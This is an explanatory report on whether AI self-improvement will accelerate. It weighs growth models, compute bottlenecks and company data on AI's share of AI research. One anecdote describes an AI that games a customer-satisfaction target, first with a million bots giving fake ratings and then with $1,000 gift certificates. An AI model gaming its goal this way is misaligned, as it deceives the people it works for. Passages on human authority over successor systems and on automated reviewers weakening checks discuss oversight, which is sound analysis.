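Checking takes time, and so does other work that AI cannot easily speed up. Favaro and Clark appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI does 90% of a project a hundred times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project takes 10.9% of its original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would be only ten times faster.

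By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and human review had become a bottleneck. Favaro and Clark point out that outside the laboratory, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. They expect such limits to set the pace of change for most people, even if AI research runs as fast as the chips allow.

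Optimists see gradual progress as a source of safety. LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (Park, 2026, iNews24). Pinker argues that a machine has to learn about the world by testing its explanations, which it can do only as fast as events unfold. If important changes have to pass through hospitals, factories and legislatures, people might notice a problem while it is still small.

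Favaro and Clark do not draw this conclusion themselves. They consider three futures: progress stalls, AI automates much of the research while people direct it, or AI builds its own successors. They think a stall, perhaps caused by a shortage of chips or electricity, would leave the most time to adapt, but they consider it unlikely. The other two would leave "far less room for preparation".

But most of these delays lie outside the laboratory. A system could go through many rounds of software improvement while a fab was still making the next chip. Slow institutions would also delay the human response, since legislatures would still take as long to pass laws. And companies have good reason to remove bottlenecks, including those that serve as safety checks. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed code changes, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs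 behind past incidents on claude.ai. This improves safety, but it also hands some of the checking to AI.

The protection these delays offer depends on what self-improvement produces. Conitzer describes three possibilities: a stronger version of today's AI, which still acts mainly through computers; AI that runs robot factories and builds new ones; and AI whose view of the world people cannot grasp at all. Slow human processes would restrain the first far more than the second. Conitzer notes that Favaro and Clark's passage about drugs and elections does not seem to describe the third, and perhaps not even the second.

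Favaro and Clark propose making some of the delay deliberate. They want developers to be able to verify that their competitors have slowed down or stopped, and they expect Anthropic would then slow down or stop too. In their post, they ask only that the world have the option to pause, though Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

### Customers and suppliers

Richard Socher, co-founder and chief executive of the startup Recursive, thinks ordinary business provides much of the restraint on self-improving AI. He has a large financial interest in the question, since Recursive is trying to build such AI and investors including the chipmaker Nvidia put $650 million into it at a valuation of $4.65 billion. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports three reasons he gave at a conference on 7 December 2026 for thinking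 fears about self-improving AI are overblown.

Socher's first reason is that self-improving AI still needs supplies. Even a factory where robots built more robots would need materials from elsewhere, and the AI would need compute. Pinker had similarly argued that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", unable to build faster processors. This dependence would not necessarily deter a machine from attacking people. It works as a form of control only if suppliers notice that something is wrong and are willing to stop selling. A system that behaved well, or whose owner paid on time, would keep getting chips. Socher replies that people who devise such scenarios show great creativity on behalf of the attacker and none on behalf of the defender.

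Socher's second reason is that companies will switch off AI that doesn't do what they want. He described telling an AI to raise a customer satisfaction score. The quickest way was to create a million bots that phoned the service line and gave top ratings. When the company insisted on real customers, the AI offered each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. Socher argues that no company would keep paying for that, so the profit motive favours alignment.

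This works for faults that a company can see and that cost it money, but less well when the harm falls on other people. In the 2019 debate, Russell gave the example of fossil-fuel companies, which kept pursuing profit for decades after they had begun planning for global warming. Lichtenberg adds that Socher's argument assumes the AI can be turned off. Socher answers that his company has enough control because it defines the rewards and the environments in which its AI improves. But people also defined the reward in his own story, and the AI found a loophole both times.

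He does accept that AI trained to hack will get better at it, and calls this a major issue. To ease people's fears, Recursive has released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Outsiders can learn something from inspecting it, but little about how a far more capable system would behave.

Socher's third reason is that a pause would mainly benefit whoever was ahead, and that other countries would not slow down until they had taken the lead. This is an argument against pausing, but it gives no reason to think self-improvement is safe. If he is right, it weakens the case for a benign outcome, because people would find it harder to stop after discovering a serious problem. Favaro and Clark agree that a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers, but conclude that the world needs better verification.

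### What has to go right

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Members' suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so widely because people had different outcomes in mind. The case for a benign outcome does not require a complete list of conditions, but it rests on three assumptions.

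The first system's goals have to be good enough, and people disagree about how good that is. Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, but Russell would not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would mean about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The standard could be lower if people could correct the system later.

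Harmless self-improvement depends on errors showing up before they become irreversible. Pinker notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. LeCun recalls that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Engineers could learn from those disasters because most people survived them. The Hugging Face hack was a similarly limited failure, and developers can learn from it. But Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. Bengio worries that as systems gain power, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

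People also need real authority over each round, which means they can refuse a successor and know enough to refuse the right one. Their position is stronger with hardware, because somebody has to approve the tape-out, pay the fab and install the finished chips, and anyone involved can stop or ask questions. A software improvement on chips already running may need none of those people, so human authority could disappear there first.

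## The case that improvement levels off, and the growth models that test it

People would have more time to refuse a bad successor if each one were harder to build than the last. Those who expect self-improvement to level off think difficulty normally rises this way, in AI as in other technologies. They accept that AI can help build better AI, but doubt that its help will grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

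### Why progress might slow down

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of large gains that AI developers can't make again. One came from removing duplicated text from training data, and the other from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Other improvements have a known ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better programming can at most double that.

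Research also requires chips, because someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A thousand extra researchers would have more ideas, but they would have to test them on the same supply of chips.

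A system can also get better at its job without getting better at improving itself, as Liu, Feng and colleagues note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026). A coding agent that fixes more bugs each month is not necessarily better at working out how to train its successor.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, has argued that computers that design computers would still run into limits on how big and fast a computer can be. In his view, self-improvement leads to the same place as ordinary engineering, and "we'd just get there a bit faster". Hawkins is surely right that there is a limit, but his argument doesn't establish how high it is. The hostile and benign scenarios may never arise if the limit is only slightly above human ability, but if it is a million times higher, a machine could do most of what people hope or fear long before reaching it.

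The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), challenges the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. One is Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", roughly that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

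Thorstad's evidence comes partly from the history of hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is a factor of about 33 million, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

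Thorstad uses the same record against Bostrom, who argued that a system's resistance to improvement, which he called "recalcitrance", could fall as the system became more powerful. Bostrom based this on the idea that machine capability had been doubling every 18 months. According to another *Summary*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replies that hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence for fifty years, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

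Much of this depends on how progress is measured. Ord points out that chess ratings, called Elo scores, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. This weakens Thorstad's inference from chess more than his inference from weather forecasting, where people care about the accuracy itself. It doesn't show that Bostrom is right, because a claim that intelligence doubles every 18 months also needs a scale on which "doubling" means something. Recent growth models mostly avoid the problem by measuring the efficiency of AI software, which has clearer units.

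### The record up to 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that there was still no sign of an intelligence explosion sixty years after Good's paper. It said that experiments in self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and that people, not models, had come up with every major new architecture. According to its figures, "loss", the error a model makes when it predicts text, followed a smooth path from 2012 to 2025, with no break or acceleration. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

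These figures were weak evidence even at the time. El Louadi calculated the paper's "observed" line from the growth of training compute and a 2020 formula that predicts loss from compute, rather than plotting measured losses. The line would therefore have stayed smooth whatever AI was contributing to research, unless compute itself had suddenly grown faster. The MMLU comparison is weak because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, even if their abilities are growing as fast as ever.

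The loss trajectory is now out of date, because figures OpenAI released in November 2026 show loss falling much faster since the start of that year than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on another measure had already sped up. The non-profit METR estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Tadepalli reports that this "time horizon" doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Part of this faster period falls within the years El Louadi examined.

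Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing it, since companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. El Louadi was right to compare results with the effort that went into them. Economists make that comparison with growth models, which they can also use to ask what would happen if AI supplied the effort.

### A growth equation for AI research

Ord starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of compute. The rate at which A rises over time, written dA/dt, is

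dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth halves by the time A has quadrupled.

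With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. Companies have kept progress going by hiring. AI could change this because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C · A

Putting this into the first equation gives

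dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^(1+λ−β)

where k stands for δ · C^λ. As long as the compute stays the same, k is constant and everything depends on the exponent, 1 + λ − β. If it is above 1, percentage growth rises as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, percentage growth falls. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means that the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

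Small differences in the exponent greatly change how A grows. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, so k is also 1. With an exponent of 1.1, the solution is A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10), where t is in years. With an exponent of 0.9, it is A = (1 + 0.1t)^10.

| Years | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
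| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After one year, the three cases are so close that they might be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. After five years, the fastest is about 18 times as far along as the slowest.

Even the slowest case doesn't level off. Its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% a year over the decade, but it still reaches 1,024, taking twice as long as the fastest case. In this model, then, growth doesn't plateau just because ideas get harder to find. A plateau requires something the equation leaves out, such as a ceiling on efficiency or a shortage of some other input.

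The equation also describes efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the amount of research AI can do grows while its level of skill stays fixed. The equation could understate the speed of progress, since AI could work on making its successors cleverer as well as cheaper to run. It could also overstate how useful the resulting systems would be. Much recent training relies on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited efficiency would make current systems good at tasks with no such check. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy lags behind.

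### How large the returns are

Most estimates concern the same model's returns parameter, λ/β, which is the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. If research labour grows at a steady rate, growth in software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate, because the extra labour then exactly offsets the rising difficulty. Researchers can therefore estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, without knowing λ or β separately.

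Writers use the letter r for both the returns parameter and the exponent in the growth equation, but these are different quantities, although both pass 1 when λ equals β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns parameter is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns parameter is still 1.2 but the exponent is 1.05, and the growth in the example would take twenty years to run away instead of ten.

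Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the returns parameter for AI software at 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that this figure counts gains in capability as well as efficiency and includes a reduction for the limited supply of compute for experiments. Tadepalli lists it alongside other estimates:

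| Basis of the estimate | Returns parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, adjusted (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The evidence supports that possibility, but not a confident forecast of either an explosion or a slowdown.

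The history of computer chips shows that returns can stay high even as ideas get harder to find. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Chip research got harder, since keeping up the pace took 18 times the investment, but each doubling of investment still went with almost five doublings of computing power (about twenty doublings against a little over four). Thorstad could fairly reply that computing power is not intelligence, but a software loop only needs the extra computing power to produce more research.

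#### Many weak researchers or one good one

Tadepalli objects to a different feature of these models: they treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

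An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this gives a returns parameter of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over longer tasks, and gets 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs.

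Tadepalli warns against reading this result as a 49% probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of them. No explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but one occurred 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

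All of this assumes either that AI already does the research or that it will keep taking over tasks at the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made research roughly 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. They add that this figure has been rising, so it could reach 15% soon, though it had not by September 2026.

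### Improvement comes in rounds

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, with each small improvement in software immediately contributing to further research. In practice, a better system must be complete before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It ranges from seconds for a change to the program around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new generation of the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

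Runaway growth to infinity is much harder when improvement happens in discrete rounds. In the continuous equation, growth in proportion to the square of A reaches infinity on a particular date. Suppose instead that A starts at 2 and is squared in rounds that each take a year. It goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after five years, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place.

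Infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still add up without limit, as they do if the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If they instead take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total never exceeds two years, and even a fixed gain per round would be enough to reach infinity.

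Solomonoff's 1985 example, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, meets both conditions. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who refined the model in 1999 and 2003, found that speeds need not keep doubling. The second generation of machines can be 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If speeds rise only in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, the total time has no limit.

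A minimum generation time changes the outcome completely. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think:

| Doubling | Speed reached | Month reached, no minimum | Month reached, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 4× | 36 | 36 |
| 3rd | 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 4th | 16× | 45 | 45 |
| 5th | 32× | 46.5 | 48 |
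| 6th | 64× | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 47.95 | 63 |

The two versions are identical for the first 45 months. Solomonoff's machine would then become infinitely fast within three months, while the machine with the three-month minimum settles into exponential growth. At the four-year mark, the machine with the minimum is 32 times as fast as at the start.

Growth is still very fast with a minimum of three months per doubling. Four doublings a year multiply speed by 16, and after six years the machine would be 8,192 times as fast as at the start, compared with 8 times for computers that kept doubling every two years. Three months is also an optimistic minimum for hardware, since a new chip has to be made in a fab, and a longer minimum would slow the later doublings further.

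Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely and expects progress in several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually progress levels off as the system nears a ceiling. If he is right, people who predict acceleration and people who predict a plateau may be describing different phases of the same process.

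Human population followed the early part of such a curve. Davidson and colleagues note that it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, 660 years to double again, and 140, 60 and 40 years for the next three doublings. More people produced more ideas for growing food, which fed more people. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, but by then the population had already grown about sixteenfold.

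The height of the plateau matters more to people than whether there is one. Ord lists several places where progress could stop, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, of the available training data and of the first system in the series. Some of these could hold progress well below what physics allows, but even a limited explosion could cause trouble. If AI made research ten times faster, without accelerating further, each year would bring a decade of progress. 80,000 Hours reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely result was about three years of progress in one, with ten possible. Even three years' worth could turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million on the same chips.

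It will be hard to tell in advance which curve AI is on. A measurement over a few months shows how strong the feedback is at that level of capability, but the feedback could strengthen or weaken later. Ord suggests that leading companies report their generation times. Unlike benchmark scores, these would show how much shorter rounds can still get.

### Whether scarce compute stops a software-only explosion

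The equation L = C · A includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli's model also leaves out. If experiments are essential, software could improve for a while on existing chips and then stall, no matter how many AI researchers there were.

The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit.

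Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 2 makes total research effort about 30 times as large. An elasticity of 0.5 makes it only 1.98 times as large, and even infinite labour would at most double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

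The first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute fairly easily, so a software-only explosion is possible if the returns parameter is high enough. The second model counts experiments at close to the size of the company's best AI models. Raw compute became cheaper, but the best AI models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

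If the second model is right, a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Neither result is reliable. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for how OpenAI split its compute in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, nine parts experiments to one part final training, although the categories may not match exactly.

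Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed over time, the second model could be badly wrong, because it assumes a constant ratio, which means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. The first model has better data, but it counts raw compute. If that were the right measure, allowing for the size of the best models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate enormously.

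The main disagreement is over whether AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms would not help by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the company's best models more powerful, and the experiments have to keep up with those models. Better judgement could help, because a researcher who can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute otherwise needed for one. Compute would still run short if AI were only as good as people at making these predictions, but the limit could keep receding if AI kept getting better at them.

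Progress may also come in bursts that end when AI runs out of things it can speed up, since Amdahl's law applies to the parts of a training process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

A shortage of compute would not necessarily end the feedback, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, and AI could help design and make those chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate the returns parameter for chip technology at about 4, and expect the returns from building more chip factories to exceed 1 once robots can do the physical work. In their model, the returns of the different loops add up, so two loops at 0.6 each could together sustain the feedback even though neither could alone.

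They put the chance that fully automated research would accelerate at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology included and 90% with chip production as well. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles, but the order is plausible. The loop that includes chip production is the most likely to keep accelerating, but it is also the slowest.

Scarce compute would therefore affect the timing of improvement more than its direction. 80,000 Hours describes two camps among people who expect AI to keep improving. Those who think software matters most expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who think chips and robots matter most, many of them economists, expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. For much of that time, the machines would still depend on factories that people run.

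## How much of AI software research is already done by AI

A company can improve its software on chips it already owns, so the software loop can start without a new factory. AI already does much of the work in this loop. People often confuse this claim with the claim that progress has become faster, or that each round of improvement speeds up the next, as an intelligence explosion requires.

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some scale until AI assistance raises the gain to 20. Progress compounds if the yearly gain then grows to 40 and 80, but is merely faster if it stays at 20. The two cases look identical for the first year after the change. The gain could also stay at 10 even if AI does most of the work, as long as that work is mainly things nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

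### Two systems from 2025

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it simplified a circuit in one of the company's chips. It also made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so it helped speed up training for the family of models it relied on, but the faster routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

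The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented the same year, rewrote its own harness while its language model's weights stayed frozen. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The gains were smaller in a comparison run where the agent that did the rewriting never changed, which suggests that the system got better at improving itself as well as at fixing software. But its designers set the procedure for choosing which versions to build on, and the system could not change it.

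### Code, tasks and working time

Most of the figures on how much work AI does now come from the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share above 90% for September.

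These percentages show who wrote the code, but not who decided what to write or whether it was worth writing. Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring research. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the improvement in the next model. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work, but this is even weaker evidence of how much AI contributes.

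Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. The effect is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. For example, if output is proportional to the square root of coding times the square root of the rest of the work, and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

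The assumption about the value of a line of code is getting harder to defend. Anthropic's October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If the company counted code the same way as in the previous quarter, which it may not have, code per engineer has grown more than fivefold since then, and research is unlikely to have grown that much.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI contributes to their work can be wrong. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR (2026) reports that newer tools seem to speed developers up, but the experiment has become unreliable because many developers now avoid work they would have to do without AI.

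In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Someone might finish ten tasks in the time that two used to take, but if eight were barely worth doing, the value of their work has risen much less than its speed. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff, which the company cited in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic counted missing answers as negative.

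### Choosing experiments and judging results

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates part of this skill by having a model design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they were well below the best experts at the start.

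This result bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of compute would stop a software-only explosion, because better-chosen experiments produce more progress from the same chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and because the test supplies the research problems, it doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks it took from its own work. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

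Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train leading models, so its tasks may differ from those that matter most inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but Epoch also found weaknesses that matter for self-improvement. A model that rates its own work above better work is poorly suited to evaluating its successor, and it is less likely to find a new training method if it accepts its first attempt.

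The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible if models are now very good at investigating a question someone else has posed, but much worse at deciding what to ask or which answer matters. Chan and colleagues describe a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, and AI agents have beaten people on one problem in safety research. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

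### Anthropic's pace of progress

If AI is making a real difference to research, models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether they are. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

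Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

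AI improves most easily at work with a clear specification, so progress on messier work could be slower. The index can also miss large differences in usefulness. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's version of the index, but Epoch found a 17-point gap between them in real work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

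Redactions had already limited what the public knew about this speedup. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

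#### Explanations other than AI assistance

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have been late to benefit from the training method behind reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

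This fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced it in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace has continued. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, so a lasting speedup is not by itself evidence of AI assistance. METR may have better evidence, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

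Human researchers also seem to have made the largest single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research, "not AI assistance". Anthropic interviewed the people involved but withheld the details. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the data quite well. This reading still leaves a smaller acceleration for AI to explain.

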